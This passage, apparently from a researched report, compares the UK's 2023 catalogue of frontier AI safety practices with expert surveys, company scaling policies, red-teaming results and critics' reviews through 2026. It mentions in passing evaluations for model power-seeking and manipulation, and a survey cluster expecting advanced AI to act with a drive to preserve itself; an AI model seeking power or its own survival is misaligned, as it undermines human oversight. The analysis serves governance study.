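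One part of the catalogue, outside testing of models, gained firmer support at the summit. According to the same ministerial statement, the participating companies agreed to support independent evaluation and testing of the next versions of their models, and those present committed to work with the new AI Safety Institute on tests before release. The participating countries committed to developing their own capacity for evaluation, depending on their circumstances. In a nine-country survey of the public that the government released with the catalogue, the share who agreed that independent experts should test powerful AI ranged from 59% in Japan to 76% in the UK and Singapore. However, like the GovAI respondents, the public approved only a general idea, and the companies made their promise without specifying how much access testers would get.

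### The catalogue and the GovAI survey compared

The table compares the evaluation items in the two documents and gives the survey's average score for each statement, on a scale from −2 to 2.

| Practice | Survey score | What the survey statement specified | What the catalogue added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment before release | 1.9 | Extensive measures to identify, analyse and evaluate risks | Sources of evidence, and a second assessment after adding safeguards |
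| Risk assessment before training | 1.6 | That companies should do one | Tests of earlier or similar models |
| Dangerous capability evaluations | 1.9 | Misuse, manipulation and power-seeking as examples | Named cyber and weapons capabilities, and tests from before training to after release |
| Third-party audits | 1.8 | That companies should commission them before release | Time, fine-tuning, versions without safeguards and freedom to share results |
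| Red teaming | 1.8 | Outside red teams before release | Red teaming at several points in a model's life |
| Pausing | 1.6 | A pause if capabilities are "sufficiently dangerous" | A pause if a model reaches a threshold without the agreed safeguards |
| Internal use of models | 1.0 | The same treatment as a release | Possible security measures before staff use a model |

The catalogue is more specific than the survey in every row, but its language is weaker, since it describes what companies *could* do, whereas survey respondents said what companies *should* do. It is not obvious which is more demanding for companies.

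Testing models during training and setting "red lines" in advance were main elements of the catalogue's two chapters on scaling and evaluation. In the May survey, both were among the 50 practices that respondents wrote in, so Schuett and colleagues never measured how many experts supported them. The survey's high agreement rates therefore do not apply to these two practices.

The catalogue also included practices that had ranked near the bottom of the survey, such as telling a state actor about large training runs and upcoming releases. Officials suggested that before training a model, companies tell the government how much computing power they planned to use and where, what dangerous capabilities they expected, and why the risk was acceptable. Like the survey team, the officials did not name a particular body. They referred throughout to "relevant government authorities" and acknowledged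 that these might still be under development.

### Who contributed, and whether officials used the survey

Officials thanked nine organisations for commenting on drafts, discussing research questions or suggesting practices: GovAI, ARC, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Alan Turing Institute, the British Computer Society, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the Future of Life Institute and the RAND Corporation. They also thanked four academics from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. They did not record who suggested what, and being thanked does not mean that a contributor endorsed the catalogue.

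The catalogue's contributors overlapped with the respondents to the survey by Schuett and colleagues. Of the 33 respondents who agreed to be named, four worked at organisations on the government's list: James Ginns and Jess Whittlestone at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Jason Matheny at RAND, and Robert Trager at GovAI. Another 12 worked at Google DeepMind or Anthropic, which saw the catalogue before publication. The two documents are therefore not independent. Where their recommendations match, this may be partly because the government consulted many of the same organisations.

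The evidence that officials used the survey itself is weaker. GovAI's *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* says the survey's results were "shared widely among policymakers in the EU and UK". GovAI also wrote memos for UK policymakers and seconded staff to the department responsible for the summit. Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote the survey, had earlier advised on AI regulation while seconded to the Cabinet Office, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's profile *Markus Anderljung*.

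None of this establishes that the survey shaped the catalogue. None of the catalogue's seven footnotes refers to the survey or to Koessler and Schuett's review. One cites *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Anderljung, Schuett and many others, but only to support the point that some training data can make a model more dangerous. The officials had so much contact with GovAI that they very probably knew of the survey, but it is unknown whether its percentages affected what they wrote. They could have found most of the same practices in the July commitments or heard about them from the people they consulted.

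### The G7 code and the Partnership on AI's guidance

Three days after the catalogue came out, the G7 countries, including the UK, issued the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* (2023), which AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, dates to 30 October. The code was also voluntary, but in it the G7 said that organisations "should follow these actions" in proportion to the risk and invited them to endorse the code, whereas the UK catalogue had nothing for a company to endorse. The G7's leaders also welcomed the code in a joint statement and promised to keep it under review.

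The G7 code had 11 points, according to Tech Newsday's *G7 to agree on code of conduct for AI developers* (2023). One of the main ones was that companies should identify, evaluate and mitigate risks throughout a system's life, which is about as general as the survey's most popular statement. In *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct for developing advanced AI*, Inflection supported the code partly because it built on the July commitments to the White House. The UK catalogue also built on those commitments, which explains some of the resemblance between the two lists.

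The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups, also issued guidance that autumn. Schuett and colleagues had listed its work on shared safety protocols among the efforts their survey could inform.

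## How companies and critics answered the catalogue in autumn 2023

The companies' policies came out on the same day as the catalogue, but they mainly answered questions the government had sent in September. Anthropic had already answered in a letter dated 5 October, according to its *Our response to the UK Government’s internal AI safety policy enquiries*.

Amazon included the UK Government's questions in its answer. On responsible capability scaling, the government asked for any policy, draft or final, on managing increasingly capable models, including "the conditions under which you’d consider it unsafe to continue AI deployment". On misuse, it asked how a company monitored its released models, how fast it responded and how it measured whether the monitoring worked. Answering these questions was harder than agreeing with the statements in the GovAI survey, because a company couldn't answer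 them by expressing general approval of safety.

Amazon gave no conditions for stopping. It wrote that its Titan models added no risk beyond a baseline such as access to the internet. It also thought researchers first needed a shared definition of "capability" and a better understanding of how capability relates to risk.

### When a company would stop

Anthropic gave the most definite answer. It had published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September, and in Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* it promised to pause scaling or delay releases whenever its models got ahead of its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials:

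- ASL-1 models pose no meaningful risk of catastrophe. A chess program is an example.
- ASL-2 models show early signs of dangerous capabilities. One might give instructions for a bioweapon that are too unreliable to use, or no better than what a search engine finds. Anthropic thought Claude belonged here.
- ASL-3 models substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines or textbooks, or can act autonomously to a limited degree.

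Anthropic had not yet defined ASL-4, which it considered too far from existing systems. Even with the defined levels, people could disagree about what counted as a substantial increase. *Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, 2024) compared the policy with the catalogue's guidance the following March. According to IAPS, the think tank that published the study, one of its top recommendations was that Anthropic and other companies should define "verifiable risk thresholds". UK officials had asked for thresholds that different observers would apply in the same way, so even Anthropic's policy, the leading example, did not fully meet their request.

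OpenAI had not finished its policy. In *Frontier risk and preparedness*, it had announced a "Risk-Informed Development Policy", which it later renamed the Preparedness Framework. In its answer to the government, OpenAI (2023) said it planned to track risks from cyberattacks, persuasion, chemical and biological threats, and autonomy. OpenAI and Microsoft already had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which had to approve either company's release of any model above a certain level of capability. The board had reviewed GPT-4, but it did not cover decisions about whether to train a model.

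OpenAI avoided the term "responsible scaling" because better algorithms can make a model much more capable without a large increase in scale. Anthropic had defined scaling to include better algorithms, so the two companies differed less on this point than their wording suggests.

OpenAI's framework came out in December. Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) reported that the company would score each risk category as low, medium, high or critical, before and after adding safeguards. It would release only models that scored medium or below, and would stop developing a model if it could not bring the risk below critical.

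Google DeepMind (2023) described a system it was still exploring, in which it would assign each model to a risk category before training. It would choose the category by comparing the model's expected performance with that of earlier models, leaving a margin for error. The category would determine the safeguards, and anyone who wanted to relax them would have to make a case to an expert committee. Starting with safeguards in place is more cautious than adding them only after a worrying test. But Google DeepMind had not settled the categories, and it thought current models were unlikely to need such measures.

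Meta (2023) did not name any capability or level of risk that would make it pause. Under the heading of capability scaling, it described its decade of research on safer AI and its support for the July commitments to the White House. Meta wrote that it had joined these commitments because they represented an "emerging industry-wide consensus" around things it had been doing for years, and it repeated that sentence under three other headings. A company that sees a list of commitments as describing what it already does can agree to it while changing very little. Meta has since adopted thresholds, which it explains in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*.

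### Who tested the models, and what they found

OpenAI gave the most detail about test results. Its red teamers researched the same questions about weapons with GPT-4 and with ordinary search tools. GPT-4 made the research faster, in some cases by several hours, without making it less accurate. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 alone was not enough to let someone obtain such a weapon, but that it could find obscure public information and explain it to a non-expert.

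Outside cybersecurity experts found that GPT-4 could explain some flaws in short pieces of code but was poor at writing programs to exploit them. It could draft realistic phishing messages if someone supplied background on the target. OpenAI then trained the model to refuse malicious requests like these.

These findings are informative, but OpenAI published no threshold for how many hours saved would have been too many. Ee and O'Brien had noticed the same gap in the July commitments.

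Anthropic's *Red teaming and model evaluations* named two outside evaluators, ARC and HELM, a Stanford project that compares language models on many tests. The company had also hired an unnamed third party to look for misuse relevant to national security. Anthropic did not give the results. It stressed that reliable evaluations are difficult to build, and wanted the US government to give its standards institute, NIST, more money for work on testing. This difficulty also affects Anthropic's scaling policy, because the company needs good tests to know which safety level a model has reached.

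Meta wrote mainly about Llama 2, a language model that anyone could download under Meta's licence. Employees, contractors and outside firms had tried to make it help with crimes or give bad medical advice, among other things. Meta had also tested whether the model could help people make nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons, and described the findings as "marginal". In August, Meta submitted Llama 2 to DEF CON, a hacking convention in Las Vegas, where more than 2,500 hackers attacked models from several companies. Meta had already released Llama 2 in July, so the hackers' findings could not affect the decision to release it.

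None of these three companies said in their answers on evaluation how much time outside testers got, whether testers could fine-tune the model, or whether they were free to publish. The catalogue covers all three points. Anyone could fine-tune Llama 2 and publish the results, but only after Meta had openly released it.

The word "independent" also covered different arrangements. Microsoft described its AI Red Team as independent of the teams that build its products, but the red team worked for Microsoft. This is a weaker form of independence than the catalogue recommended for external evaluators.

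### The Cambridge review

Within days, a group led from Cambridge had scored six of the policies, leaving out Inflection's. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues divided the catalogue into 42 practices for *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*. Fifteen reviewers, with backgrounds including AI safety, regulation and forecasting, gave a company 2 points for each practice its policy met, 1 if it "maybe" met the practice and 0 if it did not, for a maximum of 84 points. At least two people checked each score.

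The table also shows how many points each percentage implies, and the fewest and most practices a company with that total could have fully met.

| Company | Score | Points out of 84 | Practices fully met | Where it mainly lost points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | 69 | 27 to 34 | Controls on training data |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | 63 | 21 to 31 | Capability scaling |
| Microsoft | 75% | 63 | 21 to 31 | Capability scaling |
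| OpenAI | 74% | 62 | 20 to 31 | Capability scaling |
| Amazon | 58% | 49 | 7 to 24 | Reporting and information sharing |
| Meta | 48% | 40 | 1 to 20 | Security and misuse |

Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues wrote that no company was "meeting more than 82% of best practices". A reader could easily take this to mean that Anthropic met 82% of the practices, but the figure is a share of the available points:

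69 ÷ 84 = 82%

Anthropic could have earned 69 points by fully meeting 27 practices and partly meeting the other 15:

(27 × 2) + (15 × 1) = 69

It could also have fully met 34, partly met one and failed seven:

(34 × 2) + (1 × 1) + (7 × 0) = 69

In the first case, Anthropic would have fully met 64% of the practices and made some progress on all the others. In the second, it would have fully met 81% and ignored seven. The percentage does not distinguish between these cases, though the reviewers published a spreadsheet with the individual scores.

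Small differences between the companies' scores mean little. OpenAI scored one point lower than Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and would have tied with them if the reviewers had changed a single "maybe" to "meets".

The totals also depend on how officials divided their catalogue. The security chapter has eight practices and the chapter on evaluations and red teaming has four. Every practice carried the same number of points, so security counted for twice as much as testing, although officials had not suggested that it was twice as important.

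Some points depended on how a company had understood the questions. The reviewers thought Anthropic lost most of its points on data controls because it had read the government's question as being about users' data rather than training data. Its policy on training data may have been better than its answer. OpenAI lost points for a scaling policy it published less than two months later, and Microsoft lost points because it had only referred to OpenAI's unfinished policy.

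### What every company did, and what none did

All six companies met the practice "Conduct research to advance AI safety". Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues suggested that officials might have worded the practice too vaguely. Almost any AI company could point to some research of this kind, much as almost any expert could agree with the broadest statements in the GovAI survey.

No company both invited outsiders to examine its training data and shared what its own checks had found. None was fully prepared for the worst kinds of misuse, for example by having a plan to withdraw a model quickly. The reviewers also found that none did especially well at sharing information with governments. These practices are harder for a company than research, because opening up training data can expose trade secrets and withdrawing a model cuts off paying customers.

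### Whether the catalogue was "best practice"

Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues described the 42 practices as ones that companies "should be following". This gave the catalogue more authority than its authors had claimed. Officials had offered the practices as options to choose from, and the UK Government had said that best practices did not yet exist. A company that carefully chose 30 of the 42 would have lost points even though it had used the catalogue as intended.

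Part of this objection has a good answer, because the UK Government had written that it wanted readers to be able to "understand, interpret and compare" the companies' policies, and the reviewers did that. They called their work a rapid review, invited criticism and let readers enter their own scores in the spreadsheet. The comparison is useful even though low scores do not show that a company broke any rule or promise.

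The reviewers thanked Jonas Schuett, who had led the GovAI survey, for his comments, so they were not an entirely separate group of experts either.

### Soares and the missing risk assessment

In MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses*, Nate Soares wrote that he would give every company an F. He was judging whether the policies were good enough, whereas the Cambridge reviewers had assessed how well they matched the catalogue.

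Soares still saw large differences between the companies' policies, ranking Anthropic first, OpenAI close behind, and Meta last. Matthew Gray, who had read the policies more closely, rated Anthropic and OpenAI about equal and Meta last. Gray persuaded Soares to move Google DeepMind above Microsoft by pointing out that Google DeepMind had mentioned the danger of AI helping someone to assemble a bioweapon, while Microsoft had not mentioned biological or nuclear risks. The critics and the Cambridge reviewers therefore agreed fairly well about which companies had done better, but disagreed sharply about whether the best policy was adequate.

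Gray doubted that anyone could learn much from the policies alone. For instance, one company offered up to $15,000 for reports of flaws and another up to $20,000, but it was hard to know whether this mattered. He thought a proper assessment would have to include the companies' track records.

Soares failed all the companies because he believed that any technical progress towards AI smarter than humans carried an unacceptable risk. He welcomed statements about when a company would pause, but objected that companies still treated building stronger systems as the default. He would have preferred them to hold back unless they really needed to go further, and to say what would show that need. Anthropic, by contrast, had argued in its answer that a conditional pause gives a company a strong reason to solve safety problems, because solving them allows it to continue, and that it can use today's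 most powerful models to develop safeguards for the next ones. This argument works only if the problems can be solved with the time and tools available, and Soares saw only a faint hope of solving alignment even in the coming decades.

He found most of the government's requests reasonable but wrote that independent risk assessments were "glaringly missing". He was commenting on the short descriptions of the nine areas, and his criticism only partly applies to the full catalogue. There, officials advised companies to let independent experts evaluate their models, especially before release, and to limit conflicts of interest in those relationships. They also recommended outside checks that companies were following their scaling policies.

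However, Soares wanted more than outside testing. He proposed that a panel of independent actuaries estimate how much risk each company imposed on the world, without subtracting the benefits of its products. In theory, the company would then pay the public a premium for bearing that risk. Soares was right that the catalogue lacked an independent overall judgement of risk, since outsiders test models but the company combines the results. Officials did suggest that companies send the government a safety assessment before training a model, which would have given someone outside the company a chance to disagree, but the company would write that assessment too.

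Actuaries normally work from records of past losses, and there were none for the catastrophes Soares had in mind. The premium would also depend heavily on who sat on the panel. Soares wanted members who could appreciate the danger of human extinction, but people who thought AGI was far away would probably have set a very low premium.

At the summit, Rishi Sunak partly answered worries about companies judging themselves. Nappert-Rosales and Finlayson-Brown, in *The UK’s AI Safety Summit shows there is work to do*, report that he denied the companies would "mark their own homework" and said it was mainly the government's job to test AI systems and independently assure their safety. Participants in a science roundtable the day before had taken a different view, that the burden of proving safety should stay with the companies while scientists design the tests. The UK Government's summary of the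 roundtables, *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), also records a session on capability scaling that Michelle Donelan chaired. The session concluded that company policies were only a baseline, did not replace regulation and had to improve within "months, not years".

Soares raised another problem that testing alone cannot solve. A leading company's tests might show that it cannot safely continue when smaller groups are not far behind. The catalogue explains how a company might prepare to pause, but one company's pause would not stop the others.

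Other commentators were more positive. *On the UK Summit*, a commentary written shortly after the event, called the push for companies to publish substantial policies "an excellent development" because outsiders could now compare the policies and press for better ones.

### Who was not invited

On 30 October a group of nonprofits and trade unions sent Sunak an open letter. The digital rights group Open Rights Group organised it with the Trades Union Congress and Connected by Data, which campaigns for the public to have more say over data. According to Nappert-Rosales and Finlayson-Brown, the signatories complained that the summit lacked a wide enough range of expertise. The guest list left out unions, activists and campaigners, who could have spoken for the workers and communities that AI was already affecting most.

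The letter's complaint about the summit also applies to some extent to the catalogue. None of the nine organisations that officials thanked for their help was a trade union. The catalogue covers bias and discrimination, and it advises companies to draw on the experience of affected communities when they study the effects of their systems. But that advice doesn't give those communities a say in which practices go on the list. A union might have added a duty to consult staff before an employer introduces an AI system, for example, and no score based on the 42 practices could measure how companies would have done on that.

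The government acknowledged these concerns. Sunak had said on 26 October that immediate harms needed attention alongside extreme ones, and one of the summit's roundtables discussed the effects of AI on society. According to the UK Government, participants concluded that governments should involve a wide range of citizens in decisions about how AI is used, for instance on advisory boards. This agreed with much of the letter's argument but came too late to change the guest list or the catalogue.

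### The dispute over open release

Several of the government's questions did not suit Meta, which let others download its models. Once a model runs on someone else's computer, its developer cannot see what that person asks it to do. When asked how it monitored misuse, Meta wrote only "See response above", referring to a list of ways to report bugs, harmful outputs and breaches of its licence.

The UK Government had recognised this problem, writing that its chapter on misuse focused on models that companies run themselves and that many of its methods were unavailable to companies that release models openly. Such companies could still try to enforce their licences. But six of the 42 practices in the Cambridge review came from that chapter, so Meta was bound to lose points there. People who think open release is reckless will consider this fair, but someone who thinks it was acceptable for Llama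 2 could reply that Meta lost points several times for one decision.

Meta argued that if models were released openly, thousands of outside contributors could find risks and help fix them, and a wider community could check whether the models behaved as society expected. It accepted that some models were unsuitable for open release. On 31 October, dozens of researchers and technologists made a broader argument in a joint statement published by Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser. They wrote that reducing harm from AI required "openness, transparency, and broad access", as quoted in New America's *Responsible Use* (2023).

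Critics replied that an open model cannot be withdrawn if it turns out to be dangerous. Participants in one of the summit's roundtables made this point while accepting that open models help research. MIRI published a much stronger objection, in which Soares argued that AI would at some point become so capable that releasing it openly would effectively guarantee human extinction, and that open releases were already doing more harm than good.

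The two arguments partly concern different models. If Meta was right that Llama 2 gave only marginal help with weapons, the benefits of outside scrutiny could easily have outweighed the risk. For a model that gave substantial help, scrutiny would be a poor remedy, since an attacker could keep using the original after its developer published a corrected version. Officials took roughly this position, seeing benefits in opening up low-risk models and warning about riskier ones. A company applying it has to decide how much risk is too much, which Meta had not done in its answer on capability scaling.

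Despite the dispute, companies and governments agreed on 2 November to work together to test AI models. The companies that joined the statement, the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), included Meta and Mistral, a French company that also released models openly.

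## Later surveys with other experts and sharper questions

Two larger surveys in the second half of 2024 asked a wider range of experts more specific questions. One asked specialists in several fields how well particular safety measures would work. The other asked where companies and governments should set the limit for acceptable models, and what should happen when a company exceeds it.

### What 76 experts thought would work

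For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) invited 303 people to take a survey, and 76 completed it. Only 38% of the respondents specialised in AI safety. The others worked on elections and public debate, discrimination, critical infrastructure, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Academics and nonprofit staff made up four fifths of the sample. Six respondents (7.9%) came from industry, whereas nearly half of the GovAI respondents had worked at AGI companies. Of the 57 who agreed to be named, only Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind listed a leading AI developer as an employer.

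The survey covered 27 measures and four kinds of risk taken from the EU's AI Act: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, CBRN and other serious threats to public health, and harmful bias. Respondents rated how far they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce each risk, making 108 ratings in all. The survey asked them to assume that each measure was "legally required, well-executed, and overseen by a competent ...".

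The measures were also more specific than the 2023 statements. For example, auditors would be able to fine-tune the model or have other suitable technical access. A risk assessment before release would have to cover foreseeable misuse, include evaluations of dangerous capabilities and inform the decision whether to release.

The table gives the lowest and highest agreement across the four risks for the eight measures that Uuk and colleagues recommended as priorities.

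| Measure | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70% | 91% |
| Risk assessments before release | 70% | 86% |
| Third-party model audits before release | 62% | 87% |
| Outside assessment of how a company tests its models | 63% | 83% |
| Whistleblower protections | 66% | 75% |
| Risk committees, internal audit and similar structures | 59% | 79% |
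| Filtering dangerous inputs and outputs | 51% | 84% |
| Thresholds set by a third party, with an immediate halt if a company crosses one | 51% | 78% |

Respondents then picked the ten measures they thought would work best together. Almost two thirds included third-party audits. This question was a little more demanding than the ratings, because picking audits meant leaving out something else.

For each measure, at least 91% of respondents were counted as considering it technically feasible because they did not tick "not feasible". For audits, the figure was 98%. Only 24 people commented on feasibility at all.

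### Why support did not fall from 98% to 62%

These figures are not directly comparable with the 98% who wanted third-party audits in 2023. An expert might want audits because they can reveal that a model helps people build weapons, but doubt that they do much to protect elections. Without changing her mind, she would have agreed with the GovAI statement and, in the later survey, agreed for weapons but not for elections.

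Someone could also think a measure is effective and still oppose it, perhaps because it costs too much. Uuk and colleagues warned that their percentages were not endorsements, since they had not asked respondents to weigh costs against benefits.

The assumption about competent regulators probably pushed the ratings up. Respondents who expected auditors to be timid or badly informed had to put that worry aside, and several complained that the value of the measures depended on such large "ifs". The GovAI statement had said only that companies should commission audits, without specifying that they would be done well. The assumption therefore made agreement easier while another change to the question made it harder, and nobody can tell from the results how much each mattered.

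The 2024 survey is weaker than the GovAI survey in that most of the people invited did not finish it. Its highest figure for audits, 87%, represents about 66 people, or 22% of the 303 invited. In the GovAI survey, a majority of everyone invited supported audits.

Industry was especially reluctant. It made up 17.2% of the people invited, or about 52, so the response rates were roughly

6 ÷ 52 = 12% for industry

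70 ÷ 251 = 28% for everyone else

Some of this may be due to the survey's length and its timing, in the August holidays. Another 29 people started it but didn't finish. But this still means the survey provides very little evidence about whether the companies' own staff agreed.

### The reasons respondents gave

Respondents wrote about 120 pages of comments, which Uuk and colleagues summarised with some help from an AI model. Supporters of audits said that outsiders could catch problems a company had missed. They also said audits could fail because many risks had no standard test, auditors might lack expertise or independence, and a test before release might not predict what happens in the world. Several thought governments knew too little about AI to audit it well and preferred independent specialists.

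Respondents' main worry about risk assessments was who would carry them out. Several expected a company's own staff to lean towards release. Others feared that assessments would become a formality or give false assurance that a model was safe. Respondents had more doubts about assessments before training, because forecasts of a model's capabilities are unreliable. Some thought companies might use these assessments to justify training a dangerous model, and others thought they would favour large firms that can afford to comply.

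The comments also suggest why agreement varied so much between risks. Testers can check fairly directly whether a model helps with a cyberattack, but it is much harder to test whether a model will gradually damage public debate before anyone has used it.

These reservations matter for the 2023 result because the GovAI statement on risk assessment called for companies to assess their own models, an arrangement several of these experts distrusted. Many of them supported assessments only if someone independent took part, a condition that respondents to the earlier survey had no way to express.

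While preparing the survey, Uuk and colleagues had also asked 15 people at a workshop in California to rate a longer list of measures. One commented that audits are powerful only if somebody has defined acceptable risk and if a model that fails cannot be released. The other large survey of 2024 asked about both conditions.

### Who should set the limits, and how

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) was a joint project by GovAI, the University of Oxford and OECD.AI, the AI policy arm of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. In September 2024 the team, which again included Jonas Schuett, invited 379 experts, most of them from OECD.AI's network of advisers, and 166 (43.8%) took part. About a fifth of the respondents worked in the private sector and about a quarter in the public sector. Nobody in the earlier GovAI survey had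 reported working in the public sector.

The questionnaire had 98 statements, all optional, with the same five answers as in 2023. It distinguished four kinds of threshold:

- A *risk threshold* is a limit on the probability and severity of harm.
- A *capability threshold* sets out what a model can do and which safeguards would be adequate for that.
- A *red line* is a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards.
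- A *training compute threshold* is an amount of computing power used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, for example, applies extra rules above 10²⁵ operations.

The table shows the average score for a selection of statements, on the same scale from −2 to 2 as in the GovAI survey.

| Statement | Mean agreement |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify whether a company has exceeded a threshold | 1.56 |
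| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Governments should be able to enforce thresholds | 1.46 |
| Panels of governments, companies, academics and others should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Companies should make it public if they exceed any threshold | 0.81 |
| Thresholds should be numbers or ranges of numbers | 0.62 |
| Some thresholds should be based on training compute | 0.28 |
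| Governments and companies should set thresholds together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| Companies alone should set thresholds for now, and governments later | −1.03 |
| Companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The respondents clearly rejected letting companies set their own thresholds, even temporarily. Yet in the policies they published in 2023, companies mostly chose their own limits. The UK catalogue had suggested that companies consult other people about thresholds, but left the choice to the companies.

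Respondents were most divided on whether to base some thresholds on training compute. They mostly agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a model is too dangerous (1.20), and gave some support to using it to identify models that need a closer look (0.68). Supporters pointed out that compute is easy to measure, while critics replied that developers can get around a compute threshold and that better methods soon make it outdated. Many respondents had no view on finer points, such as whether there should be at least two compute thresholds (13.7% did not know and 24.2% neither agreed nor disagreed).

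Respondents also wanted risk thresholds to be justified (1.42), but no method of justification stood out. Expert opinion scored 0.63, limits borrowed from other dangerous industries 0.61 and cost-benefit analysis 0.59. A person can mildly favour all three, but the methods will sometimes give different results. A model with enormous benefits might pass a cost-benefit test at a level of risk that a nuclear regulator would never accept. Almost a third of respondents (32.2%) were neutral on whether thresholds should be numerical.

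### What should follow a breach

According to the summary of the thresholds survey, experts wanted companies to disclose a breach and inform key stakeholders, but otherwise "did not agree on what measures AI companies should take". The scores for individual statements show rather more agreement. Respondents favoured examining a system further if it exceeds a risk threshold (1.49), pausing if it crosses a red line (1.27) and adding safeguards if it exceeds a capability threshold (1.23). All three scored higher than public disclosure.

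The agreement on red lines comes partly from how they are defined, since anyone who accepts that a model has crossed a red line has little reason to object to a pause. The same was true of the "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities in the GovAI survey's statement on pausing.

Support for pausing was weaker when the condition was less specific. Pausing development if a model exceeds a capability threshold and the company has no adequate safeguards scored 0.83. The more general idea of using capability thresholds to decide whether to pause scored 0.50, with 21.7% of respondents neutral, and produced more disagreement than almost any other statement.

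Opinion was evenly balanced on the most consequential rule. One statement said that, because estimates of risk are unreliable, exceeding a risk threshold should *not* automatically prevent release. It scored exactly 0.00. An average of zero could mean that hardly anyone had an opinion, but other figures in the survey rule this out. The statement was not among the five with the most neutral answers, so at most 21.7% were neutral. Nor was it among the five with the most "I don't know" answers, so at most 8.7% chose that. At least

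100% − 21.7% − 8.7% = 69.6%

must therefore have taken a side, and the two sides cancelled out. The wording makes the result harder to interpret, though. Someone might have disagreed because she wanted a strict rule, or because she thought estimates of risk were reliable enough already.

The worker at the California workshop had raised a similar question about audits. An audit that finds too much risk has much less effect if experts cannot agree that the finding should stop a release.

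### Differences between the private sector and others

Schuett and colleagues found that private-sector respondents slightly opposed using training compute to pick out models for scrutiny (−0.17, compared with 0.79 for other respondents). They were also less supportive of telling an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold (0.50, compared with 1.33). The GovAI survey had found a similar gap between company staff and others on notifying a government before release.

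These comparisons probably involve very few people. All five private-sector averages in the published list are whole numbers divided by 12, such as −2 ÷ 12 = −0.167 and 6 ÷ 12 = 0.5. The averages for the other sectors are all whole numbers divided by 33, such as 26 ÷ 33 = 0.788. The simplest explanation is that the team compared 12 people with 33, perhaps because only they had answered every statement. With 98 statements to compare, about five such gaps could also be due to chance. But two surveys with different respondents have found a gap in the same direction on telling public bodies, which makes that gap more believable than it would be from either survey alone.

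### Whether the questions led respondents

The thresholds survey had no question about whether thresholds were a good idea. Schuett and colleagues warned that this omission may have implied that they were, and that asking about computing power and capabilities may have suggested that thresholds should depend on such features of a model. Some respondents questioned the whole approach in their comments, and four thought the fixed answers left too little room for people who rejected the survey's assumptions.

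This is a real weakness, but the thresholds survey was less vulnerable than the earlier GovAI survey to respondents who agree with whatever they read. Every statement in the GovAI survey proposed something for companies to do. The thresholds survey included statements that contradict one another, such as that only governments should set thresholds and that only companies should. Respondents firmly rejected several of these statements.

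The team also held a consultation open to the public on the OECD.AI website, where 45 people answered broader questions in their own words. Most of those who discussed computing power thought it should only complement other kinds of threshold. The responses are a poor measure of public opinion, since the participants included people who had also answered the expert survey, such as the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the policy researcher Lennart Heim.

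### Machine-learning researchers who do not work on safety

Both surveys from 2024 mostly reached people who already worked on AI policy or on the harms of AI. Field (2025) surveyed a different group for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. Two thirds of the respondents were academic researchers, and only 9% worked on AI safety.

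Field found two clusters of respondents, one that saw AI as a tool its users can control and switch off, and another that expected advanced AI to act more like an agent, with a drive to preserve itself. Overall, 43% agreed that people overstate the catastrophic risks of AI, and 42% that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. Yet 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so at least a fifth agreed both that the risks are overstated and that researchers should be concerned about them. Only 17% thought that safety work often slows progress and wastes time.

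Many respondents did not know the ideas behind the debate. For instance, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things along the way, such as their own survival. Those who knew the term better were less likely to call the risks overstated. Unfamiliarity with the research may explain some scepticism, as Field suggests, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), and people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it. Field also had respondents read a short passage, usually about the dangers of advanced technology, and it barely changed their views.

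These results give some weight to the complaint that the GovAI survey over-represented safety-minded people. A large minority of Field's respondents doubted the premise on which much of the 2023 list depended, though they might still have supported many of its practices. A person who sees AI as a tool may want companies to test it before selling it, as they would test a car or a drug, but might see little point in testing whether a model seeks power or in pausing development when it seems to. Field did not ask about any of these practices, so this is a guess.

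### The Delphi study of 2026

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a still larger survey, a Delphi study in which 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. They estimated how much harm each risk would cause by 2030, first if companies and governments carried on as before and then if they made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce it.

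For 18 of the 24 risks, the experts put the probability of a catastrophe at 10% or more if nothing changed. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. For AI with dangerous capabilities, the average estimate was 21.5%, which fell to about 12% with pragmatic efforts to reduce the risk.

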